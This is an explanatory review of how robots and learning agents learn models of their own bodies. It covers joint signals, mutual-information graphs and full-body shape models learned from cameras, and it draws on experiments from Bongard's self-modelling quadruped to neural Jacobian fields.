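# How Robots and Learning Agents Tell Their Own Bodies from the World

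## What a robot senses, and why its own body is not given to it

Self-modelling in robotics is the study of machines that learn about their own bodies from experience, including how many limbs they have, how the limbs connect and move, and how much space they take up. A related branch of machine learning studies agents, many of them simulated, that learn which parts of a scene respond to their actions. In both fields, the agent has to find the boundary between itself and everything else from raw signals. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues (2010) argued in their review *Body Schema in Robotics* that a robot that can build and revise a model of itself saves its programmers work and can keep operating after wear, a breakage or a change of tool. Psychologists also build such robots, because running a theory of how people sense their bodies on a machine requires them to specify every detail of it.

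Most working robots do not learn what their own body is, because engineers supply a description of it in a file. The most common format is URDF, the Unified Robot Description Format. According to *Beyond URDF* (Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita, 2025), a URDF file records which rigid parts (links) connect through which joints, the offset, axis and limits of each joint, the inertia of each link, and sometimes pointers to 3D shapes. It does not state the robot's degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways it can move), so somebody has to count the joints. With the file and the current joint angles, a program can compute where the hand is without having to work out whose hand it is.

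The description file describes the robot as designed, which may differ from the actual robot. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, fitted a model to a real six-axis arm without a description file, using camera images, joint readings and a small number of measured hand positions. Half of its predictions of the hand's position were within 6.4 mm of the truth, while the nominal model, even after calibration, had a median error of 11.7 mm. This shows that a supplied model can be less accurate than a fitted one, but a single arm is little evidence about factory models in general.

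### The signals

Without the file, a controller has only its signals. In the barest version of the problem, *On the Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents* (2020) describes a "naive agent" that can drive its motors and read its sensors but has no description of what the motors do. *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (2018) formalises this as two lists of numbers, a sensory state s = [s1, s2, …] and a motor state m = [m1, m2, …]. Entry 14 of s might be the brightness of a pixel, the pressure on a fingertip or the angle of an elbow, and nothing in the list marks which. *Grounding Perception* (2018) argues that no single input means anything to such an agent, and that inputs get whatever meaning they have from the agent learning how its motor commands transform them.

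Most experiments give the learning system some information about its inputs. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, used a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, and specified which of the system's inputs were joint angles and which were pixels. At each moment the system received 36 numbers about the robot (29 joint angles, four for the orientation of the trunk, three for its position) and one colour image from a fixed camera about two metres in front of the robot. The system had no model of the skeleton and no label linking the 36 numbers to any figure in the image.

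A camera image is a grid of colour values, with no label for which pixels show the robot's arm and which show the table. It is also a poor guide to posture. *PAIR* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hand's appearance depends mostly on its pose relative to the camera, T_CE = T_BC⁻¹ T_BE, where T_BE is the hand's pose measured from the robot's base and T_BC is the camera's. If the hand and camera move together, the hand looks much the same even though the arm's posture has changed. If only the camera moves, a gripper that appeared to the left of a mug can appear to the right of it.

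Joint readings are the robot's main form of proprioception, a body's sense of its own posture and movement. Encoders, small sensors at the joints, measure the angles. Angles have no size in them. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths a and b, a shoulder angle p and an elbow angle q. The hand sits at

x = a cos p + b cos(p + q), y = a sin p + b sin(p + q).

The encoders measure the joint angles p and q but not the link lengths a and b. When p is 0° and q is 90°, the hand is at the point (a, b). With these same readings, one arm's hand could be 30 cm out and 25 cm up, and another's 20 cm out and 40 cm up.

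A touch signal also doesn't tell a robot where the touch occurred. On the iCub, a child-sized humanoid with artificial skin over most of its body, a touch on the forearm activates certain sensors. *Body Models in Humans and Robots* (Hoffmann and Longo, 2022) describes how the robot's software locates the touch. A calibration table gives each sensor's position relative to the wrist, and a model of the skeleton uses the current joint angles to calculate the wrist's position and orientation relative to the waist. The software combines the two to locate the touch relative to the waist. The table and the skeleton model have to be stored because no live signal contains them. People can lose the equivalent step through brain damage. Hoffmann and Longo quote a patient from 1911 who said, "I feel you touch me, but I can't tell where it is".

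An agent also has access to its motor commands, the signals it sends to its actuators, such as a target angle or a torque. The controller can keep a copy of these commands for its own use, which physiologists call an efference copy. Although commands originate inside the agent, they aren't quite enough to identify its body. The copy records only what the controller sent, so it doesn't show whether the arm hit a wall or had no power. A command also doesn't include a description of what it moves.

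People seem to use efference copies partly to work out their own posture, because human position sense is noisy and its signals reach the brain late. Robot encoders are typically accurate and fast, so Hoffmann and Longo see no need for efference copies in working out a robot's posture. But a robot can't tell from its encoders alone whether it made a movement or somebody imposed it, because the readings are the same either way.

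Robots also lack some signals that animals have. In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) point out that few robots have skin all over, that existing robot skin mostly registers one kind of stimulus, and that robotics includes little research on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

Robots can do useful work despite this, and some evidence suggests that they can do without proprioceptive input altogether. Most current robot policies (learned functions from observations to actions) take in camera images together with joint angles or hand position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed everything but the images. They taught a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the height to 72 and 90 cm. The policy with posture readings failed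 all 60 trials. Without the readings, it succeeded in 47 trials with the same cameras and in 59 with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the posture readings had let the policy memorise its training movements. So a robot can have these readings without having a usable grasp of its body. The successful version still relied on knowledge of the body, though. The engineers put the cameras on the hand and had the policy output displacements of the hand, which something else had to convert into joint movements, presumably using the kinematics that came with the robot.

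### Models of the body

One kind of stored knowledge that could fill the gaps is a forward model, a learned function that predicts the next sensations from the current state and the motor command: ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), m(t)). The difference between the predicted and actual sensations is the prediction error. If a command normally bends the elbow by ten degrees but the reading changes by twenty-five, something other than the command accounts for the extra fifteen. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues list this comparison among the uses of forward models, along with acting before slow feedback arrives. A forward model may be just a table of past inputs and outputs, or it may contain variables that represent physical features of the body, such as the angle of the elbow.

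The body schema is the representation of the body's parts and positions that guides movement. Psychologists contrast it with the body image, roughly the conscious picture of the body. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) adopts Graziano and Botvinick's definition, in which the schema encodes the body's form, the limits on how its parts can be arranged, and how a given arrangement affects touch, vision and movement.

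The best argument for distinguishing body schema from body image comes from two patients of the neuroscientist Jacques Paillard, whose cases Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues describe in a review. G.L. could say where on her body someone had touched her and mark the spot on a drawing, but could not point to it on her own body. R.S. did not consciously feel touch and could cut or burn herself without noticing, yet her hand went straight to the place she had been touched. The distinction is less clear than these cases suggest. In the same review, Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues object that "body image" lacks a positive definition and tends to include whatever the schema leaves out, and they suspect that the brain has many partial representations of the body rather than two.

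A self-model is a robot's learned, predictive model of its own body. The term covers quite different kinds of model. Chen, Gao and colleagues' humanoid learned one that predicts, from its joint angles, the region of space its body fills. Chen and Tan's self-model consists of explicit joint axes, and they warn that a good fit to images does not by itself establish accurate kinematics, because the model may still have the joints in the wrong places.

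### Ownership and agency

Philosophers call the thin sort of self at issue here the minimal self. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), Shaun Gallagher distinguished the minimal self, which has no extension in time, from the narrative self, which involves identity and continuity over a life. He divided the minimal self into body ownership, which is taking a body or limb to be one's own, and the sense of agency, which is taking oneself to be the cause of an action or its effect. If a nurse lifts a patient's arm, the patient normally has ownership of the movement but not agency.

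Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues propose that ownership breaks down when the senses no longer match in their usual way, for instance when the seen arm and the felt arm differ. Agency, in their account, breaks down when sensation doesn't match what was predicted from the command. They add that these are simplifications, because context matters in both cases.

De Haan and de Bruin (2010), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, do not accept the division between ownership and agency. They re-examined the examples meant to support it and concluded that the two are closely related, modulate each other and come in blends. Prescott and colleagues hold that the two are conceptually distinct, but that each is a matter of degree and they may share some underlying mechanisms. De Haan and de Bruin's objection seems serious for human experience but has less force for robots, because an experimenter can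 cut the power to a robot's motors and leave its encoders running, which removes one kind of evidence and keeps the other. Applied to a robot, "ownership" and "agency" describe only which signals the program attributes to which source, and do not imply that the robot feels anything.

### Three questions under one word

"Self" runs together at least three questions that a robot might have to settle.

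*What shape is my body?* This is what the URDF file answers, and what the two-link arm could not get from its encoders.

A robot alone in front of a camera does not have to work out which of the things it sees is its own body, but it does once a person or a second robot comes into view. Chen, Gao and colleagues note that earlier self-modelling work assumed the robot was alone. Their working definition of the self is the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. Infants of three to five months already detect a match of this kind between felt and seen limb movements.

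An agent can affect things outside its body. For example, a person can move a pointer precisely with a computer mouse, but Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) report in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* that the body schema does not include such remotely controlled tools, because they are not continuous with the body.

Chen, Gao and colleagues have a robot learn to recognise itself first, with no body model, and then learn its shape from the figure it has selected. This avoids an apparent circularity, since a robot seems to need some notion of its shape to pick itself out, but must pick itself out before it can learn its shape by looking. Recognition errors carry over into the learned shape. When they deliberately replaced half of the selected silhouettes with the other figure's, the overlap between the learned body and the true one fell from 0.90 to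 0.11, where 1 is perfect.

### Six test cases

Six situations pull these questions apart. In the table, the answers are those an ordinary onlooker would give.

| What the robot senses | Part of its body? | Moves in step with its joint readings? | Responds to its motor commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own moving arm | yes | yes | yes |
| Its unpowered arm, while someone else moves it | yes | yes | no |
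| A stick in its gripper | disputed | yes | yes |
| Its mirror image | an image of it | yes, reversed | yes |
| An identical robot that imitates it | no | yes, with a delay | yes, through the other robot |
| A lamp it can switch on | no | no | yes |

A robot's own moving arm is harder to identify than it seems. The arm's appearance changes with every posture, its base hardly moves, and its shadow and a cup it is pushing both move along with it.

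When a robot's unpowered arm is moved, the camera and joint encoders record matching motion, which suggests that the arm belongs to the robot, even though no command explains the motion. A robot that relied on commands to identify its body would wrongly exclude the arm, as well as any joint with a dead motor.

A stick held in the gripper moves rigidly with it, so by geometry alone the stick would count as part of the body, like a long finger. But the robot can put it down. Evidence from animals doesn't settle whether a held tool belongs to the body. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues describe recordings from macaques that had spent about five minutes pulling in food with a rake. Some neurons that had responded to things seen near the hand now responded to things seen along the whole length of the rake, but not when the monkey merely held it.

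A robot's mirror image matches its movements perfectly and without delay, but it appears behind the glass, where there is no body. In the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised in 1970, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's face where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal then uses the mirror to find and touch the mark on its own face, researchers commonly count this as self-recognition, though what a pass shows is in dispute.

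When an identical robot imitates a robot's movements, appearance can't help the robot tell its own body from its double's. The only remaining clues are the imitator's small delays and mistakes, and a better imitator has shorter delays and makes fewer mistakes. The robot also controls its double in a sense, since the double moves when it does.

A lamp that a robot controls looks nothing like a limb and does not affect the joint readings, but it may respond to commands more reliably than the arm does. If responding to commands makes something part of the robot's self, the lamp is part of it. It is then hard to exclude the patch of light on the wall, or the person who looks up when the lamp comes on.

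## Working out the body's structure from movement and joint signals

A robot can learn much about its body's shape without seeing it. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that programs for identifying a robot's kinematics, the geometry of its links and joints, mostly need only proprioception and touch. The robot moves, records its sensor readings, and searches for a body that would have produced them.

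### Choosing movements that separate rival bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson tried to have a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints infer its own structure. The robot had a sensor at each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its trunk. It used the joint sensors only to check that the motors had reached their commanded angles, so everything it inferred about its structure came from how its trunk tilted. Its program assumed the body had eight limb segments but had no information about how they connected.

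The procedure ran in a loop:

1. The robot performs an action, which is a set of target angles for its motors, and records the tilt. The first action is random.
2. The program builds 15 candidate bodies in a physics simulator. It runs the recorded actions on each one, compares the simulated tilt with the real tilt, and keeps altering the candidates to improve the match.
3. It searches for a new action on which the candidates disagree most about the tilt that will follow.
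4. The robot performs that action, and the program goes back to step 2 with the extra data. Candidates that can't account for the new reading give way to variants that can.

Suppose two candidate models of the robot's body remain, one with a certain segment attached to the trunk and the other with it attached to another leg. If both models predict that an action will tilt the robot forward by 5°, performing it won't help the robot choose between them. But if the first model predicts that another action will tilt the robot forward by 12° and the second predicts a backward tilt of 3°, the measured tilt will contradict at least one of them.

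Each method had 30 experiments of 16 actions and used about the same amount of computing. When the method chose its actions, the best model had its segments connected correctly in 13 experiments. A version that performed 16 random actions and then fitted its models to all the data at once got 7 right, and a version that alternated random actions with model fitting got 8. The difference between 13 and 8 is not decisive with 30 runs each, but the models' average error was also lower with chosen actions, at 7.3 cm compared with about 9.7 cm for random ones. The improvement seems to have come from choosing the actions, since alternating acting and modelling did little by itself.

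The robot still got its own structure wrong more often than not, and it could not check this directly. Its only internal sign of error was how much its 15 candidate models disagreed with each other. Runs with less disagreement tended to end with more accurate models, though the correlation was moderate (0.425). The team took the best model from the run with the most agreement, used it to develop gaits in simulation, and ran those gaits on the real robot. The robot moved forward fairly consistently, which it did not do with random movements, but the distances differed from the predicted ones.

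Then the team removed the lower part of one leg. The robot restarted the loop from its best earlier model and performed another 16 actions. The shortened leg was 9.7 cm long, and the robot's estimate was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 cm and 4.6 cm for the two versions with random actions. It then used the corrected model to develop a different gait and could move forward again. The recovery was more limited than the original discovery because, after the damage, the program kept the arrangement of the limbs fixed and changed only their sizes. It could represent a shorter leg but not one reattached in a different place.

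The small number of actions mattered to Bongard, who had planetary rovers in mind. A damaged rover can't try hundreds of thousands of movements, he told Scientific American, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." A few actions were enough because the simulator already included gravity and the mechanics of rigid bodies, so the robot only had to learn about its own body.

### Learning without a simulator

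In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm learn a model of itself without a simulator. According to *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), an announcement by Columbia University's engineering school, they moved the four-jointed arm at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. They trained a neural network on this data, and after less than 35 hours its predictions matched the physical arm to within about four centimetres. They did not train the network for a particular task, but the arm later used the same model to pick up objects, drop them into a container, and write with a marker.

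With an error of four centimetres, the arm succeeded at the pick-and-place task every time when it could recalibrate its position between the steps of a movement. When it had to carry out the whole task from the model with no feedback, it succeeded 44% of the time.

Kwiatkowski and Lipson's arm needed around 100,000 data points, while the four-legged robot needed 16 actions. The robots differ too much for an exact comparison, but dropping the built-in physics clearly increased the amount of data needed. It also made the result harder to inspect. Bongard's team had chosen simulated bodies partly because a person can look at one and see whether its legs are in the right places, which is hard to do with a neural network.

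Movement data may determine a robot's skeleton or only allow good predictions of it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) approached this question in *Reconfigurable Robot Identification from Motion Data* with a robot that has a 20-sided trunk and four legs with three motors each. The legs can go on different faces of the trunk, and each link can attach at any of 12 angles. They simulated about 200,000 left-right symmetric versions, each moving its legs in random rhythms, and trained a network to identify the configuration from the motion. On 40,000 test robots, the network picked the right leg placement from 30 options 96% of the time and the right angle for a link from 12 options about 75% of the time.

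So the motion carries a lot of information about structure, but Hu and colleagues' data included the trunk's position in space, which ordinary motion sensors measure poorly. Without it, accuracy on the link angles fell to 59%. In a test on two physical robots, with readings from a tracking camera, the network got every leg placement right but only half of the link angles on one robot and two thirds on the other. The network was also selecting from a family of robots it had trained on, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar body.

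### Which signals go together

In all of these experiments, the program could identify each input in advance. Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin (2023), in *Machine learning driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology*, instead started from proprioceptive signals in no particular order. These signals covered position, movement and effort, according to *How robots learn to recognize themselves*, an interview from MIRMI, the Munich institute where they did the work. They aimed to find out from the signals alone which ones come from neighbouring parts of the body.

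Their tool is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. For two signals X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values and p stands for how often each value or pair occurs. The result is in bits.

For example, two rotation sensors might each report only "left" or "right", and each report "left" half the time. If both are on the forearm, they always agree, so reading one removes all uncertainty about the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If they are on unrelated machines, they agree half the time by chance, and their mutual information is 0 bits. If one is on the upper arm and the other on the forearm, they usually agree, because the forearm mostly follows the upper arm but sometimes turns the opposite way. If they agree three quarters of the time, their mutual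 information is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits.

If sensor B were mounted upside down, its readings would differ from A's wherever they used to match, but the mutual information between the two would stay the same. Mutual information is therefore a useful measure for a robot that doesn't know how its sensors are oriented.

Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin build what they call a proprioceptive information graph, in which each signal is a node and mutual information describes the relations between signals. Such a graph can reveal a skeleton. Suppose a third sensor, C, is on the hand and agrees with B three quarters of the time, as A does, and that its disagreements with B are unrelated to A's. C and A will then agree only 62.5% of the time, which gives about 0.05 bits of mutual information. The graph has two strong connections, A–B and B–C, and one weak one, A–C. Removing the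 weak one leaves the order of the parts along the arm.

Real robots have many more signals than this, and Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin used machine learning to look for the connections among them that reflect the mechanics. They then used the inferred connections to guide a search for the rest of the body's geometry. Their published data include recordings from a six-legged robot and a humanoid.

Mutual information does not show why two signals are related. If a walking program swings the left front leg and the right hind leg together, sensors on those two legs will share a lot of information even though the legs are at opposite corners of the body. Random, independent joint movements avoid this problem, which is one reason so many of these experiments begin with them.

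### Which joints move which sensors

Jiang, Zhang and Wong (2024), in *Robot Body Schema Learning from Full-body Extero/Proprioception Sensors*, tested connection more directly. They covered robots with inertial sensors, small chips that measure acceleration and rotation. For each sensor, they trained a neural network to predict the sensor's position and orientation from the joint angles, so that the acceleration and rotation implied by the predictions matched the sensor's measurements. Then they checked, for each joint, whether turning it changed the predicted position and orientation.

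The answers go in a table of ones and zeros. Here is a small example:

| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor c | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only joint 1 moves sensor a, so joint 1 connects a's link directly to the base. Sensor b moves with joints 1 and 2, so its link is one joint further out. Sensor c's link is also one joint further out, but past joint 3. The body is therefore a single link that branches into two, like a palm with two stiff fingers. The program merges sensors with identical rows because they are on the same link.

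Noise can produce a table that fits no possible body, such as one in which every sensor depends on two joints, leaving no link attached directly to the base. The program then looks for a valid table that differs from the noisy one in as few entries as possible. Checking every valid table is impractical because, by Jiang and colleagues' formula, five joints and five links allow 155,520 labelled structures, and six of each allow about 12 million.

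Jiang and colleagues' program recovered the correct structure for six simulated robots with five joints each, and for a real six-joint industrial arm, the UR5e, with two cheap sensors on every link. An earlier method they ran for comparison, which groups sensors by how much information they share, failed on the real arm, as did a plain neural network trained to predict the sensor readings directly. Their network had some geometry built in, because it worked with positions and rotations of rigid parts, and the program assumed a body without closed loops.

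A link without a sensor can leave the body's structure ambiguous. If an arm has two joints and a sensor only at its tip, the table shows that both joints move the tip but not which joint is nearer the base, so two structures fit the data equally well. In the palm example, however, the palm's sensor isn't needed. Both fingers depend on joint 1, and each also depends on a joint that the other doesn't, so there must be a link between joint 1 and the fingers' separate joints.

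### Keeping the model up to date

A robot's model of its own structure may become wrong when its body changes. Kwiatkowski and Lipson tested this by replacing one piece of their robot arm with a 3D-printed part that extended the gripper and changed its angle. According to Evarts, the robot detected the change, retrained its model on new random movements, and went back to its pick-and-place task with little loss of performance. This goes beyond the earlier robot's recovery in that nobody had restricted in advance which features of the body could change. However, the test used a single deliberate alteration, while real wear tends to be gradual and to affect several joints at once.

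Later models learned from cameras instead of joint signals. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a 12-joint robot that learned how it moves from one first-person camera, with no prior information about its shape. The paper gives damage detection and recovery as a main use for such models. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reports that a robot arm with a visual self-model recognised damage and compensated for it.

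A damaged robot can sometimes recover without correcting its model of its body. It can keep the model of its intact body, try out gaits, and avoid those whose results differ from the model's predictions. The robot then avoids relying on a broken leg without identifying which leg is broken. A six-legged robot has coped with missing legs and failed motors this way. This may be enough to get the robot home, but it would need an accurate description of its new body for other tasks, such as judging whether it can fit through a gap.

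*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoids that improve after deployment, reports that designers typically train a humanoid's control policies beforehand and then freeze them, even though the hardware wears and the sensors drift. It adds that existing safeguards for robots that update themselves rarely cover updates to the body model. That seems like a gap, because a robot whose body model has the wrong arm length can hit things it expected to miss.

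### Whose signals?

All of these methods start with a set of signals that somebody has already chosen. Suppose a technician connects the joint encoders and motion sensors of a second arm, standing across the room, to the same computer. Jiang and colleagues' program would find that the second arm's sensors move only with the second arm's joints. Its table of ones and zeros would look the same if both arms were on one base, so the program would output one robot with two arms. A motion sensor lying on a table would be just as hard to exclude because, like a sensor screwed to the robot's base, it doesn't move with any joint.

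An information graph does slightly better with the second arm, because two unrelated arms share no information and so form two separate pieces of the graph. But two independently moving arms on a heavy stand could produce the same two pieces, and nothing in the graph identifies either piece as the robot's own.

Jiang and colleagues' method uses joint angles and ignores motor commands, so it works on an unpowered arm that somebody else moves. It counts a stick in the gripper as part of the hand if the stick carries a motion sensor, and dropping the stick changes the inferred structure much as losing a finger would.

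A learned model of a body's structure doesn't identify an individual robot. In *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*, Bongard (2009) had several four-legged robots with similar bodies share their self-models, which sped up learning. If the same model fits every robot in the team, a robot can't use it to work out which one it is.

For a factory arm, the wiring is enough to identify which joint signals are its own, because engineers connected those signals to its controller. Wiring works less well for a robot that also receives data from cameras on the walls or from other machines, because some of the devices connected to its controller are not part of its body.

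*Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control* (2019) starts with a scene in which the robot's points have not been identified. It scores each point i by its responsiveness, R_i = I(ΔS_i; A), which is the mutual information between the point's movement ΔS_i and the control input A, and treats the points that score above a threshold as the body. Because the score relies on commands, it excludes an unpowered arm. It also favours points that move a lot, because real measurements have limited precision, so the base of an arm, which hardly moves, could fall below the threshold.

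## Learning which part of space the body fills

A method that finds the body by its movement can miss the base of an arm, which can still knock things over. A robot reaching around a crate has to know where its base and elbow are as well as its hand. Most of the self-models described so far predicted a few quantities, such as the tilt of a trunk or the position of a gripper, which aren't enough to determine whether the forearm will clear the crate. A fuller model describes the space the body takes up in each posture.

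### Querying one point at a time

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that takes the three coordinates of a point in space and the robot's joint angles, and outputs the distance from that point to the surface of the body. The distance is negative if the point is inside the body. For a point 3 cm above a level forearm, the correct output is 3 cm. If the arm rises by 3 cm, the output for the same point should fall to zero, and if the arm rises a little further, the output should become negative. To draw the whole body in a given posture, a program holds the joint angles constant, queries many points, and joins the ones where the output is zero.

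The team placed five depth cameras, which measure the distance to whatever each pixel shows, around a small robot arm, one on each side and one above. The arm moved to random postures, and for each one, software merged the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. The team collected 7,888 of these clouds from the real arm, each recorded with the arm's joint angles. At about 8 seconds per posture, this took roughly 17 hours. They collected another 10,000 clouds in simulation.

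A cloud of surface points contains no distances for the empty space around the arm, so the training uses penalties instead. It penalises any output other than zero at a scanned point, any surface that faces the wrong way there, and any output close to zero elsewhere. It also penalises outputs that don't change by one centimetre for every centimetre travelled, as a true distance does.

The predicted body was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. The scans of the real arm were noisy, so some of that error may come from the cameras. The network could also predict the body in postures it had not trained on, and its weights took up only 1.1 MB.

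A planner can also use the network in reverse to find a posture that touches a ball. It takes points on the ball's surface and adjusts the joint angles until the network's outputs at those points reach zero. To check for a collision, it queries points on the obstacle. In a simulated test with a 20 cm block in the way, the planner found paths that it predicted to be safe for 95 of 100 targets, and 92 of those paths were free of collisions.

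Chen and colleagues used the same reverse search to diagnose faults. They unplugged the data cable of one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°, and the gap between the predicted body and the scanned one grew sharply. A program then tried many random sets of joint angles and kept the set whose predicted body best matched a single new scan. The search returned about 90° for the dead joint whatever angle the controller had commanded, which identified the broken motor.

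In a second test, the researchers attached a 3D-printed plastic stick to the end of the arm. The error grew again, but the inferred angles matched the commanded ones, so the program reported a change in the body's shape. After 50 new postures and about eight minutes of further training, the self-model included the stick. The program could report only this diagnosis or the one from the first test, so it would have had to classify a displaced camera as one of the two.

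Chen and colleagues separated the robot from the room by discarding every scanned point outside a box they had defined in advance. The network learned to treat all the remaining points as part of the body. If a mug had stood still inside the box throughout the recording, the network would have learned it as part of the body, because nothing in the training distinguishes it from the arm's base, which also never moves.

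### A single ordinary camera

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five depth cameras with one colour camera about a metre from a four-jointed arm. They recorded 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with the arm's joint angles, and kept 2,000 of them for testing.

The model has three networks. A coordinate network processes a point's position, and a kinematic network processes the joint angles. A prediction network combines their outputs to predict the point's density, which is high where the body is, and its visibility, which is high where the camera could see the body. To predict one pixel, a program takes 64 points along the camera's line of sight, multiplies density by visibility at each, and adds up the results. Parts of the arm hidden behind other parts should add nothing, because their visibility is zero. Training reduces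 the difference between the predicted silhouette and the real one.

A single fixed view normally can't distinguish a small nearby object from a large distant one. Hu and colleagues got around this by using the arm's first two joints, which swing the whole arm sideways and up and down around a point that the camera faces. Turning the arm in front of a still camera produces the same silhouettes as moving the camera around a still arm, so it is like having many cameras. The program therefore rotates the query point backwards by the first two joint angles and gives the kinematic network only the other two. Hu and colleagues present the method as needing no prior knowledge of the robot's kinematics, but this step builds in how two of the four joints turn.

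Training sometimes stalled at the start because most of each image is background, so a network could reach a fairly low error by predicting an entirely black image. The team restarted those runs and trained on the centre of the image for the first 200 iterations.

To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one link with a bent copy. This changed the arm's outline at the same joint angles, so the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's. This prediction error shows that something has changed, but not what. After they retrained the model on sets of 10 to 10,000 images of the damaged arm, its predictions matched the arm again.

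### How each point moves

A neural Jacobian field describes how each point would move if the motor commands changed slightly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, write this as

δx = J(x, I) δu.

Here x is a point in space, I is the current camera image, δu is the list of small changes in the motor commands, and δx is the resulting movement of the point. J, the Jacobian, is a table with one column per motor. Each column gives the direction and distance the point moves per unit change in that motor's command. The *Nature* version, *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2025), describes the field as the sensitivity of all 3D points to the robot's actuators.

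For a two-motor example, take the earlier flat arm with links of 30 cm and 25 cm, its shoulder at 0° and its elbow at 90°, so that the hand is at (30, 25). Turning the shoulder moves the hand by (−25, 30) cm per radian, and turning the elbow moves it by (−25, 0) cm per radian. If the shoulder command increases by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) and the elbow command by 0.02, the hand moves by

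0.01 × (−25, 30) + 0.02 × (−25, 0) = (−0.75, 0.30) cm,

which is 7.5 mm to the left and 3 mm up. The same command moves other points differently:

| Point | Per radian at the shoulder | Per radian at the elbow | Movement for this command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | (−25, 30) cm | (−25, 0) cm | (−0.75, 0.30) cm |
| Elbow | (0, 30) cm | (0, 0) cm | (0, 0.30) cm |
| Mug on the table | (0, 0) cm | (0, 0) cm | (0, 0) cm |

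The columns also indicate the body's structure. For example, the elbow motor doesn't move the elbow itself, so the elbow point must be on the link before that joint. The Jacobian field gets this kind of information from video, whereas Jiang and colleagues used motion sensors attached to the robot.

To collect training data, Li and colleagues used twelve cameras to record the robot carrying out random commands for two to three hours. The robot carried out a command and settled, and all the cameras took a picture. The command then changed by a random amount, and the cameras took another. Existing software measured how far each pixel had moved between the two pictures. During training, the network receives a picture from one camera and produces the field, which a program uses to predict the pixel movement that another camera recorded. The network infers the robot's posture from the picture and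 receives no joint angles, so the method suits soft robots, which often have no joints to measure.

After training, one camera is enough. About 12 times a second, a controller searches for the command change that would move chosen points on the robot the way the operator wants. Li and colleagues tested four robots:

| Robot | Command channels | Error in predicted pixel movement (640 × 480 image) | Error after moving to a target |
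|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed hand driven by air pressure, partly soft | 15 | 1.2 pixels | 5.0 millibars of pressure |
| Allegro, a rigid four-fingered hand | 16 | 1.3 pixels | under 3° per joint and 4 mm per fingertip |
| Soft platform that bends and twists like a wrist | 4 | 3.6 pixels | 7.3 mm, carrying added weights |
| Poppy Ergo Jr, an arm costing about $270 | 6 | 6.8 pixels | under 6 mm |

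The cheap arm had the worst pixel error because its motors have slack, so the same command doesn't always produce the same movement. It still drew a square and the letters "MIT" in the air, although its training had not included those movements.

The team also glued a wooden rod carrying 350 g of weights to the soft platform, which made it tilt visibly at rest. Although they did not retrain the network, the controller still brought the platform to within 7.3 mm of its target because it kept comparing where the points were with where they should have been.

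The method depends on the camera seeing what determines the robot's movement. A camera may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, and the same leg command moves the body quite differently depending on whether it is. *Robot, know thyself*, an account from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, adds that the team has to retrain the system for each new robot and that the system cannot sense touch or force.

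### Who supplies the outline

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the black and blue arm stood in front of a uniform background. Their program classified pixels by colour and removed anything that stayed the same from image to image, which worked because, as they note, only the robot moved. The networks therefore trained on silhouettes that already separated the robot from everything else.

Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, built a similar four-jointed arm and tested it without the plain background. They scored how well the silhouettes matched the true outline by dividing the area the two shared by the total area that either covered, so 1 is a perfect match. The colour method scored 0.16 against colourful leaves, about 0.15 against pictures of pigeons, and 0.25 in an ordinary laboratory. The silhouettes included parts of a roof and dark objects near the arm.

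They then replaced the colour rule with a network that classifies each pixel as robot or background, and the scores rose to between 0.67 and 0.71. That is a large improvement, but about 30% of the combined area was still in only one of the two outlines. The clutter tests also measured only the silhouettes, so they don't show how accurate a body model learned from them would be. In the humanoid experiment mentioned earlier, silhouette errors did carry over into the learned body, although they came from a second figure rather than clutter.

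The new network still needs outside help, because it trains on images in which the robot's pixels are already labelled. The result also depended on the arm's colours. Rezvani and colleagues printed the moving links in black plastic and the base in white to make the segmentation leave the base out, so the learned body had no base.

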